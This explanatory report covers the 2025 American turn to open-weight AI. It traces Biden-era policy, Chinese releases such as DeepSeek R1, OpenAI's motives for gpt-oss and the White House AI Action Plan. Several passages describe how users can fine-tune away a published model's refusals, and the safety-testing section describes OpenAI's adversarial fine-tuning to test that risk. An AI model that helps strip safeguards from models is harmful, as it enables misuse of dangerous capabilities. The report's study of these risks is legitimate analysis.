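# The 2025 American turn to open-weight AI models: company strategy, state policy and what they showed about US intentions

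## Open-weight models and the American position before mid-2025

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The White House made such models a declared aim of American policy in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. On 5 August, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Both officials and OpenAI presented the move to open weights as an answer to Chinese competition. Before the plan, the government had declined to commit itself for or against open-weight models.

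### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers that determine the results. The developer sets them by feeding the model enormous quantities of text while an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule, US officials explained that they focused on weights because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has the product of that spending.

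The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers can reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed provider, and the operator can log requests, refuse some of them and cut customers off. Publishing the weights removes these controls, because people can then use and change the model without the developer seeing what they do. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is the fullest official account of the consequences. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, such as text in a neglected language, at a small fraction of the original cost. They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to anyone. They can also train away the refusals that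 the developer built in and pass the altered model on.

The developer also cannot take the release back. A site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can delete a file, but everyone who has already downloaded it can go on sharing it. NTIA's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator. Licence terms do little to control how people use a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models in breach of Meta's licence. Safety researchers usually treat the permanence of a release as a danger. For a foreign government it is also an attraction, because neither the US government nor an American developer can switch off a model that its ministries already hold, though the ministries will still depend on the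 developer for newer versions.

People often call such models "open source", but the term overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that permits nearly any use, modification or redistribution. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, warned against conflating open models with open-source software. Many open models have more restrictive licences, and nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its weights, as a programmer can with source code. Özcan and colleagues also stress that without the training data and code, an outsider can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Most of the models in the American debate, including Meta's, are only open-weight.

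### From GPT-2 to Llama

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the largest version, citing the danger that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released bigger versions in stages and published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. GPT-3 followed in 2020 as a paid service, and OpenAI sold its later language models the same way. Besides the commercial argument for selling access without releasing the weights, OpenAI had a security argument. It told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because it ran the service. NTIA accepted the point but also noted that keeping the weights closed had not stopped those hackers from using the model.

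Meta became the main American source of open weights. It gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. It made Llama 2 free for most commercial use that July. A year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. The trade journalist McKay wrote in *NTIA Recommends Monitoring, But Not Restricting Open-Weight AI Models* that Llama 3.1 rivalled the best closed models and beat them on some benchmarks. Google, Microsoft and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI also published weights, though companies did not always publish their most advanced models. The American supply of open models near the frontier therefore depended heavily on the decisions of Meta, a company that earned its money from advertising.

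### Federal policy from October 2023 to May 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on open-weight models and report back, but set no rule on them. In section 4.6, Biden acknowledged that open weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards (Federal Register, 2023).

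NTIA published its report on open-weight models in July 2024, drawing on 332 written comments. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, measure it against thresholds fixed in advance, and keep the power to restrict access if a threshold was crossed. It also suggested monitoring the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one. Restrictions work best before that time runs out, because a published capability may be impossible to withdraw.

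NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after someone had released the dangerous model, when the restriction could no longer achieve much. But the experts in Bateman and colleagues' group, who included sceptics of openness, knew of no compelling case in which a major company had released an open model that it clearly should have kept back. Monitoring was a defensible response to both facts, but it left outsiders unsure whether restrictions would follow. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the position as neither endorsing limits nor ruling them out.

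NTIA's chapter on geopolitics already contained most of the arguments that officials would use in 2025. Foreign developers who could build on free American models might not create their own or adopt those of "countries of concern", the official term for China and other adversaries. Wide use of American models would also help the United States set international norms. The risk was that China could use American weights for military purposes, and so get around the controls on advanced chips that Washington had imposed in 2022. Both the benefits and the risk depended on the good models being American, and NTIA wrote that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models developed in other countries.

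The last Biden measure was the AI diffusion rule, which the administration announced on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions by destination. Officials and commentators usually speak of three tiers, although the legal text uses country lists. Here, the third tier means Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China.

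| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed weights trained on more than 10^26 operations | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies | No licence, if the buyer certifies compliance | No licence, under security conditions | No control |
| Most other countries | Small orders free; beyond that about 50,000 chips per country for 2025–2027, with more for approved data-centre operators | Presumption of denial, with an exception for companies from the first tier that meet security conditions | No control |
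| Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | No control |

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the aim was a world whose AI "runs on American rails". Governments in the middle tier could double their allocation by aligning their export controls and security practices with Washington's. Poland and the Philippines were in that tier. Six months earlier, NTIA had named them, along with South Korea, Taiwan and France, as like-minded partners on open models.

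The last column of the table is uniform because the Bureau of Industry and Security left published weights out of its controls altogether, for practical reasons. It knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, because their developers had used less computing power and lacked the closed companies' secret improvements in method. It also found that the benefits to small firms, independent researchers and governments outweighed the risks "for now". Users could also fine-tune an open model without making it subject to the controls, provided the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

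A second exemption removed the licence requirement for any closed model less capable than the best published open-weight model, since a thief would have no reason to steal it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that no existing model met the threshold for control, and that the threshold would rise automatically as open models advanced. The exemption applied wherever the open model's publisher was based, so a sufficiently strong Chinese release would have loosened American controls on American companies.

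A country in the middle tier faced limits on the chips it could buy and would find it hard to obtain the most powerful closed weights, though its citizens could still use American models online. Open weights were the only form of advanced AI it could possess without US permission.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening companies and insulting dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It did not mention open weights. Commerce later told GAO, Congress's auditor, that the announcement had only begun the rescission process and that the rule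 would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

### DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Kimi K2

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach a few months earlier with o1, a closed model that hid most of its working from users. R1 came close to o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for access through its own service. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and published a paper describing the training method. It also released six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. A week later the American chipmaker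 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

R1 did not fit the assumptions behind American policy well. DeepSeek reported that R1's base model used 37 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in the diffusion rule. An American company could have exported a closed model trained with that much computation without a licence. At least some of the secret methods that officials had counted among the closed developers' advantages were also now in a public paper. But OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead again within months, according to Özcan and colleagues, before an updated R1 brought DeepSeek back into close range.

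Other Chinese companies also released open-weight models. In April the e-commerce group Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of eight models ranging from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion. All carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and users could switch the step-by-step reasoning on or off. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot built it to write software and operate other programs, and asked only that very large commercial products display its name. Meta's Llama 4, which also came out in April, fell short of expectations.

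American developers took up the Chinese models because they were good for their size, cost nothing to license, and could be chosen to fit a team's hardware and then adapted. A developer who ran the weights on American servers sent no data to China, which removed the main objection to using DeepSeek's own app. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers within days, and in February the search company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions on which the original followed the Chinese government's line. The extent of adoption by July is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, but it is impossible to tell from a download count who is using a model or for what.

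CSIS had asked in its brief whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if regulation led the United States to leave the market. By mid-2025 Chinese models were replacing them even though Washington had not restricted any American release. Most of the strongest American developers had chosen not to publish their best models.

### What an outside government wants to know

A ministry in Warsaw or Manila choosing models for its public services could follow these events and still not know what the United States wanted. Washington had limited its access to chips and then dropped the limits, and had left open weights unrestricted "for now". Meta published its models for its own reasons. If American officials and an American company both supported open weights, the ministry would have to judge what that showed about American intentions.

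A signal is a statement or action from which an observer infers the actor's intentions. An intention is the goal the actor means to pursue, including in later decisions that the observer cannot yet see. The ministry's practical concern is whether American developers will still publish strong models in three years, and whether an American government would let them.

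## Why OpenAI released open weights in August 2025

OpenAI had considered giving away a language model well before DeepSeek released R1. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware. The email became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit between OpenAI's co-founders, and the developer Simon Willison (2026) posted the passage on his blog. Altman wanted to release the model before Stability AI, known for an open image generator, or another company released one. He expected this to discourage others from publishing equally strong models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI never released that model.

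### From January to August 2025

At the end of January 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". Later reports mostly quoted only that phrase, but the full answer, which Willison also reproduced, was much more guarded. Altman said that some colleagues disagreed with him and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority". Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, added that OpenAI had made no final decisions, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also conceded in the same session that OpenAI would have a smaller lead over its rivals than in previous years.

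On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in "the coming months", after consulting developers (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, 2025). He said the company had been thinking about such a release for some time, but "now it feels important to do" (Silicon UK, *OpenAI To Release Open-Weight AI Model*). In April he told an audience at the TED conference that the model would be better than any open model then available (Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Confirms Planning Open Source AI Model*).

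OpenAI missed its first release target of June. Altman attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", which he did not explain further (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*). On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests, writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo). The OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark made the same point, writing that this model "can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

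The release came on 5 August. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new closed model, as Windows Central noted.

OpenAI announced its plan for an open model in March, almost four months before the AI Action Plan was published. Even the July launch date that OpenAI abandoned was earlier than the Action Plan. The Action Plan therefore cannot have caused the decision to release an open model, although OpenAI could still draw on it when presenting the model.

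### What OpenAI published

Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller, and a router picks four of them for each token. The larger model therefore uses only about 4 per cent of its parameters at a time, which makes it fast, but the computer still has to hold all of them in memory. To reduce the memory needed, OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. At the more usual 16 bits, the larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes and need three 80-gigabyte chips, whereas the compressed version fits on one. The figures below come from OpenAI's release announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), and the accompanying technical document, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The test scores are for the models' highest reasoning setting.

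| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Memory needed | 80 GB (one data-centre chip) | 16 GB (a good laptop) |
| Nearest paid OpenAI model | o4-mini | o3-mini |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, without tools | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| General knowledge, average over 14 languages | 81.3% (o4-mini: 85.2%) | 75.7% (o3-mini: 80.7%) |

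OpenAI was then selling o4-mini and o3-mini as its smaller reasoning models, below the stronger o3. It claimed in the announcement that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini on several tests of programming, general problem-solving and tool use. The model card describes its performance only as approaching o4-mini's. gpt-oss-120b had the weaknesses of a small model. On a test of questions about people, it gave false answers 49 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for o4-mini (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). It also handled only text, while most of OpenAI's recent closed models could process images or audio.

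Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s. Even if every chip had run at its full rated speed, about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, the total would have been about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold in the Biden administration's diffusion rule.

OpenAI released the models with a usage policy and under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them without paying the company. Alibaba had chosen the same licence for Qwen3. Meta's Llama licence is more restrictive, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate terms. Altman had mocked that requirement as "silly" on the day of the March announcement.

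### The safety tests

Users can train away a published model's refusals, so OpenAI tried to modify gpt-oss-120b as an attacker would. It trained the model further on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, producing a version for each field that no longer refused requests. It used its own reinforcement-learning system, which most attackers would not have, and VentureBeat reported that the model could also browse the web during the tests. Neither version reached the "High" capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

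This was a more demanding test than checking whether the published model refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final judgement itself. It also could not test training methods that attackers might invent later.

OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to make open models in general more dangerous in biology, because at least one existing open model already came close to the deliberately altered gpt-oss on most of the tests. According to VentureBeat, the models compared included the Chinese models Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's updated R1. NTIA had recommended this kind of reasoning about marginal risk a year earlier. By this reasoning, the Chinese releases that put OpenAI under competitive pressure also made its own release easier to justify on safety grounds.

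### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not publish the models' training data or training code. The model card describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI would not tell Axios what the models were trained on (*OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China*). Jackson suggests that the copyright lawsuits against the company were the likely reason. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* suggests instead that rivals could have used the data and code to reverse-engineer OpenAI's technology. OpenAI did not confirm either explanation.

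OpenAI also kept o3 and the forthcoming GPT-5 closed, and the design of gpt-oss revealed little about them. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, observed before the release that OpenAI had used only publicly known components. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported the view that this was deliberate. Goldman also wrote that OpenAI had withheld the routing mechanism, but the model card describes the mechanism, which is standard.

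OpenAI was less protective of the models' reasoning. Users of gpt-oss can read its whole chain of thought, most of which OpenAI had hidden in o1, and a rival can use that text for distillation. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, recalled that OpenAI had earlier cited the risk of Chinese firms using its technology to improve their own models as one reason for not releasing open models. Publishing a model weaker than o3 reduced that risk but did not remove it.

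### How giving a model away could pay

OpenAI earned nothing directly from people who downloaded gpt-oss. It also risked losing some sales, because customers who paid for o4-mini could now run a similar model on their own machines. The release made commercial sense only if other gains outweighed that loss.

Free competitors had already reduced the revenue OpenAI stood to lose by releasing open weights. OpenAI told reporters at the launch briefing that most customers of its API, the paid service through which programmers use its models, also used open models from other developers, though it would not give a figure. Many businesses ran free models for simple tasks and paid for the best closed models only when they needed them, according to *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta* (Albergotti, 2025). If those customers switched from Qwen to gpt-oss, OpenAI would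 still earn nothing from the simple tasks, but the customers would be using its formats and tools and could move a program to one of its paid models with little rewriting. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with the API, and in the announcement it directed anyone who wanted images or built-in tools to the paid models.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Albergotti that customers would "pick one provider that is able to give them everything" and that the release would be "very good for our existing business". Google already offered both closed models, called Gemini, and smaller open ones, called Gemma.

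Some customers could not use a cloud service. Naveen Rao, then a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Goldman about a bank that would not let customer data leave its own systems and a manufacturer that wanted AI in factory machines without an internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said OpenAI could not supply a whole project if part of it had to run in the client's own data centre. OpenAI's early partners for gpt-oss included AI Sweden and the French telecoms company Orange, and their work included running the models on their own premises. Axios reported that OpenAI also pitched the models to countries that wanted to store data locally and depend less on American cloud providers.

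In his 2022 email, Altman gave another commercial motive, which was to make the market less attractive to others. Albergotti similarly suggested in 2025 that if gpt-oss became popular, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek might invest less in their own open models. The hope of deterring rivals was plausible when the likely rival was a start-up looking for investors, but less so against Alibaba and Meta, which could pay for their models out of other businesses.

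### Reputation and national competition

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and critics had long accused it of abandoning the openness in its name. Musk, by then a competitor, had sued it. According to The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025), OpenAI was under pressure to share the workings of its technology in the spirit of its origins when it released the models. Altman's statement that day referred to the company's 2015 mission.

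In the statement, Altman also presented the release as an American contribution, saying he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". A stack is the layers of technology on which developers build their products. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), a policy statement published the same day, offered the models to governments as a way of building on "US-led rails".

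Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already used this language on the day of the March announcement, when he wrote that "democratic AI" needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party. He said open models spread democratic principles and closed ones protected America's strategic advantage. Rao told Goldman that the company was "talking out of both sides".

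At a dinner with reporters in San Francisco after the launch, Altman said that if OpenAI had not acted, "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models". He called this a factor in the decision and added, "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large" (wording from Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025) dates the dinner to 14 August, and Windows Central credits the resulting interview to CNBC.

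The remark is good evidence that Chinese models influenced the decision, but it does little to establish why they mattered to OpenAI. Widespread use of Qwen would weaken American influence, but it would also mean that fewer developers used OpenAI's products. Altman would have had reason to worry about losing those developers even if Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had been based in an allied country.

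### Comparing the motives with the release

OpenAI's statements fit several motives. The release may be better evidence of why the company acted, because each motive would have led it to prefer a somewhat different product.

| Motive | Timing | Size and ability | Licence | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win back developers | Soon after rival open models become popular | Best in its size class, on hardware developers have | As permissive as Qwen's | Only what rivals also withhold |
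| Serve customers with private data | Whenever demand is high enough | Small enough for a customer's own machines | Commercial use; a private contract would do | Anything customers do not need to run or adapt the model |
| Support sales of better models | When a stronger paid model exists or is close | Useful, but clearly below the best paid model | Permissive, to spread use | The best models and the methods behind them |
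| Repair reputation | After public criticism | Hardly matters | Fully open source | As little as possible |
| Help the US compete with China | After Chinese models spread abroad | Better than the best Chinese open models, in many languages | Free for foreign users and governments | Nothing that would slow adoption abroad |

Free competition grew stronger in early 2025, while critics had been complaining about closed models for years and banks had always had private data. OpenAI had no firm plan to release open weights in January, but it had announced one by the end of March. That timing fits both the wish to win back developers and the wish to compete with China. The stronger competition also helps explain why OpenAI did not act on the idea in 2022, when it had a motive but no free rival of comparable strength. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, so it gave away something close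 to o4-mini just as it had a better model to sell. This seems to support the sales motive, although the two-day gap may be an accident of delays, since OpenAI had aimed to release gpt-oss in June and then in mid-July. The broader sequence is easier to see as planned because, according to Willison, Altman had said in April that GPT-5 was only a few months away.

The sales motive best explains the size and ability of what OpenAI released. In April, four months before the launch, Rao predicted to Goldman that OpenAI would release a model that was big but not too big, because it could not afford to compete with its own paid products. This prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. The memory requirements also suit developers and customers with private data.

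The evidence on national competition is mixed. Jackson lists DeepSeek's R1 at 70 per cent on AIME 2025, well below gpt-oss-120b's score without tools, but does not specify whether that was the original R1 or the stronger update. OpenAI tested Chinese models for its safety study but declined to publish capability comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen, leaving others to "make up their own minds". If OpenAI had mainly wanted to show that America had retaken the lead, it would have had good reason to publish the comparisons.

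The models' language scores fit the national motive less well. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on mostly English text while promoting it as a help to emerging markets. On a test of general knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6 per cent in French, 72.3 per cent in Swahili and 62.4 per cent in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. The smaller model, which an organisation with little money is more likely to be able to run, scored 50.1 per cent in Yoruba. Users can improve performance in their own language, but they have to fine-tune the models themselves, as AI Sweden was doing for Swedish.

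OpenAI said that developers requested a permissive licence more than anything else, and it gave them one. The needs of customers with private data do not fully explain this choice, because OpenAI could have sold those customers copies under contract and kept the weights from everyone else. A free public licence makes sense if the aim was to reach people who were not yet customers, for commercial or national reasons.

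OpenAI held back about as much information as Meta and DeepSeek did, and avoided calling its models open source. The Allen Institute for AI published much more about its OLMo models, including their training data. A company chiefly trying to recover a reputation for openness would have published more than OpenAI did, so reputation probably influenced the announcement and the July delay more than the product. OpenAI also kept o3 and GPT-5 closed, as one would expect if it was motivated by sales. This does not count against the national motive, since a government may also prefer its companies to keep their best technology from rivals.

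Competition from free models, especially Chinese ones, probably determined when OpenAI released the weights, and the need to protect its paid business probably determined what it released. These commercial motives are enough to explain the release, but they don't rule out a national motive as well, because a patriotic company and a profit-seeking one would have done the same on most points.

The two would be more likely to differ over later releases. OpenAI would not commit to a schedule for further open models, so a foreign ministry that adopted gpt-oss had no promise of a successor. If OpenAI's reasons were mainly commercial, the next model would depend on what its competitors were giving away. William Falcon, chief executive of the developer platform Lightning AI, told Goldman that he expected OpenAI to respond if its open model began to "meaningfully lag".

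## What the AI Action Plan promised open models

OpenAI made no commitment to publish further open models, so a foreign ministry that wanted assurance about supply would have had to look to the US government. The White House set out the government's position in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which gives open models about a page. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, signed the plan. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025), it contains more than 90 recommendations, and the administration issued three executive orders alongside it. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government, not to private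 companies.

### The case for open models

The AI Action Plan begins its passage on open models by giving open-source and open-weight models a single definition: models that "anyone in the world" can download and modify. That includes Chinese companies, and nothing later in the passage narrows the definition.

The AI Action Plan also lists who benefits from open models. Startups can use them flexibly without depending on a closed model's provider. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside vendor. Academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The arguments about startups and sensitive data match the commercial demand behind gpt-oss. Most open-weight releases come without training data, so they do not fully meet the academic need.

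Nathan Lambert, who had helped write the Allen Institute for AI's submission to the White House, published a line-by-line reading in Interconnects the same day, titled *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He cared most about the academic benefit, because he thought it would have the largest long-term effect on the pace of research. He worried that universities would soon have computing power but no fully open models close enough to the frontier to be worth studying.

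None of these benefits depends on a model being American. Lambert wrote that most startups using open models already used Qwen, though larger companies hesitated to adopt Chinese models. The White House therefore needed a separate reason for wanting American models, which was that the country should have "leading open models founded on American values".

Officials did not define those values in the passage, but they had discussed them just before it, where they asked for AI that respects free speech and reflects truth instead of "social engineering agendas". They recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. They also wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". An allied government might agree with this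 position on free speech but not on climate change, and the next American administration might take a different view.

The White House added that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research. This influence would come from habit and compatibility, since developers who build on one family of models write software for its formats and share modified versions, which gives newcomers a reason to choose it too. Officials wrote in the plan's introduction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. NTIA had made much the same case in 2024.

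The passage ends with the qualification that the decision to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government's part is to create "a supportive environment". This gives companies some assurance that Washington will not stop them from publishing their models or press them to do so. The assurance is loose, because "fundamentally" leaves room for exceptions, and officials neither adopted the thresholds that NTIA had proposed nor promised never to restrict a release. Washington did later treat open models leniently. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had exempted American open-weight models from its new safety review of frontier models.

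The qualification also means that officials declared a national need and left private companies to meet it. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the government as a facilitator. Lambert thought the wording explained why leading Western companies published so few open models, since the choice was theirs. He wrote that the government could mostly stay out of the way if the models were to come from companies such as OpenAI and Google. But he also wanted investment in organisations that could publish strong models without harming their own business.

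### The five recommended actions

The White House followed the argument with five recommended actions. It attached no sum of money to any of them.

| Action | Who acts | What they can do | Where money would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power | NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with industry | Convene buyers and sellers and encourage common terms | Private buyers and investors |
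| Form partnerships with technology companies on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | NSF, which runs the NAIRR pilot | Ask companies to share computing power, models, data and software | Mostly the companies |
| Build a lasting operation for NAIRR | NSF | Prepare an organisation that can serve more researchers | Congress |
| Publish a new national strategy for AI research | OSTP | Set priorities for federal research spending | Research budgets that Congress approves |
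| Encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models | NTIA | Convene meetings and persuade | NTIA's existing budget |

The financial market is the most unusual idea. Lambert explained that a startup or laboratory often has to sign a two- or three-year contract to get a thousand AI chips at a low price. The White House proposed spot and forward markets like those for commodities. A laboratory could use the spot market to buy three months of chip time at the current price, or the forward market to fix a price now for chips it would need next year. A company with spare capacity could sell it. The agencies could help traders agree on a standard unit of computing, but they had no power to make cloud companies offer short contracts.

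NAIRR gives academics access to computing power, data and paid AI services. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* noted that NAIRR was still a pilot but had bipartisan support in Congress.

Only the recommendation to NTIA mentions open models, and it concerns their use, not their production. A startup that got cheaper chips could keep its model closed, and a small business that took NTIA's advice could download Qwen, since officials did not limit the outreach to American models. Lambert still welcomed the outreach, which he had not expected. US companies release few open models because they see little business value in them, and more users could change that.

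The White House did not use the government's purchasing power to support open models. Rebecca Heilweil noted in FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) that officials had not encouraged federal agencies to use them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested in 2023 that federal purchasing rules could give open technology the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies defended the omission to FedScoop, saying that proprietary software was often appropriate and that the Action Plan was the wrong place to be too prescriptive.

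### Encouragement without funding

Lambert viewed the plan favourably. He concluded that the White House wanted more investment in open models "for the right reasons", and he thought its endorsement would influence Congress, agencies and companies even though the executive branch has few ways to distribute money by itself. He had reservations about scale, because NAIRR gives small amounts of computing power to many researchers, which helps them run experiments but does not produce a strong open model.

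By OpenAI's figures, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which a thousand chips working together could supply in about three months. If NAIRR divided the same thousand chips among a hundred university groups, each group would need 24 years. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the chip time would cost about $4 million, before failed experiments, data and salaries. A government could afford that many times over, but somebody would have to decide to spend it in one place. Lambert thought OSTP understood the problem and hoped it would follow through.

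Only Congress can appropriate money, so it would be unfair to fault an executive plan for not doing so. Lambert also reported that AI was the one area of NSF grants to escape major cuts, and that a recent budget law let companies count AI training costs as research expenses, although this mainly helped large firms. The plan is better compared with what the administration did for AI exports on the same day, using powers it already had. Trump ordered agencies to make loans, guarantees and insurance available for exports of American AI, but gave no similar order for open models.

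### Exporting complete packages

Trump's order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme in which groups of companies would offer foreign buyers complete AI packages. Each package had to include chips and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government would support the packages it selected with diplomacy and finance, subject to the law and available appropriations.

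In *Promoting the Stack*, the AI policy think tank IAPS put the unused lending capacity of the Export–Import Bank at more than $100 billion and that of the government's development finance corporation at $11 billion. These sums cover all the lenders' work, not only AI, and IAPS judged that even all of it would add little to the finance already available to American companies. The finance could still persuade an exporter to enter a market it would otherwise neglect.

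Open weights could help such a package. Exporters could earn money from the chips, hosting and applications, and the buyer would know that it could keep the model if the relationship broke down. But the point of an open model is that users can combine it with whatever they like, and a package makes those choices for them. IAPS saw a conflict with the White House's wish for allies to build on American technology, because a buyer who receives everything from chips to applications has little left to build. Kratsios answered that governments in poorer countries struggle to choose among American products, while Chinese companies sell packages that are easy to understand.

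The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out how open models would fit into export packages. Americans normally have to own and control at least 51 per cent of the company behind a model. An open-weight model from an allied country can qualify without this if an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. An American company could therefore include a French developer's open-weight model in a package for Kenya. A closed model from the same developer would fail the ownership test, because the Commerce Department allows exceptions only for packages sold in the developer's home country.

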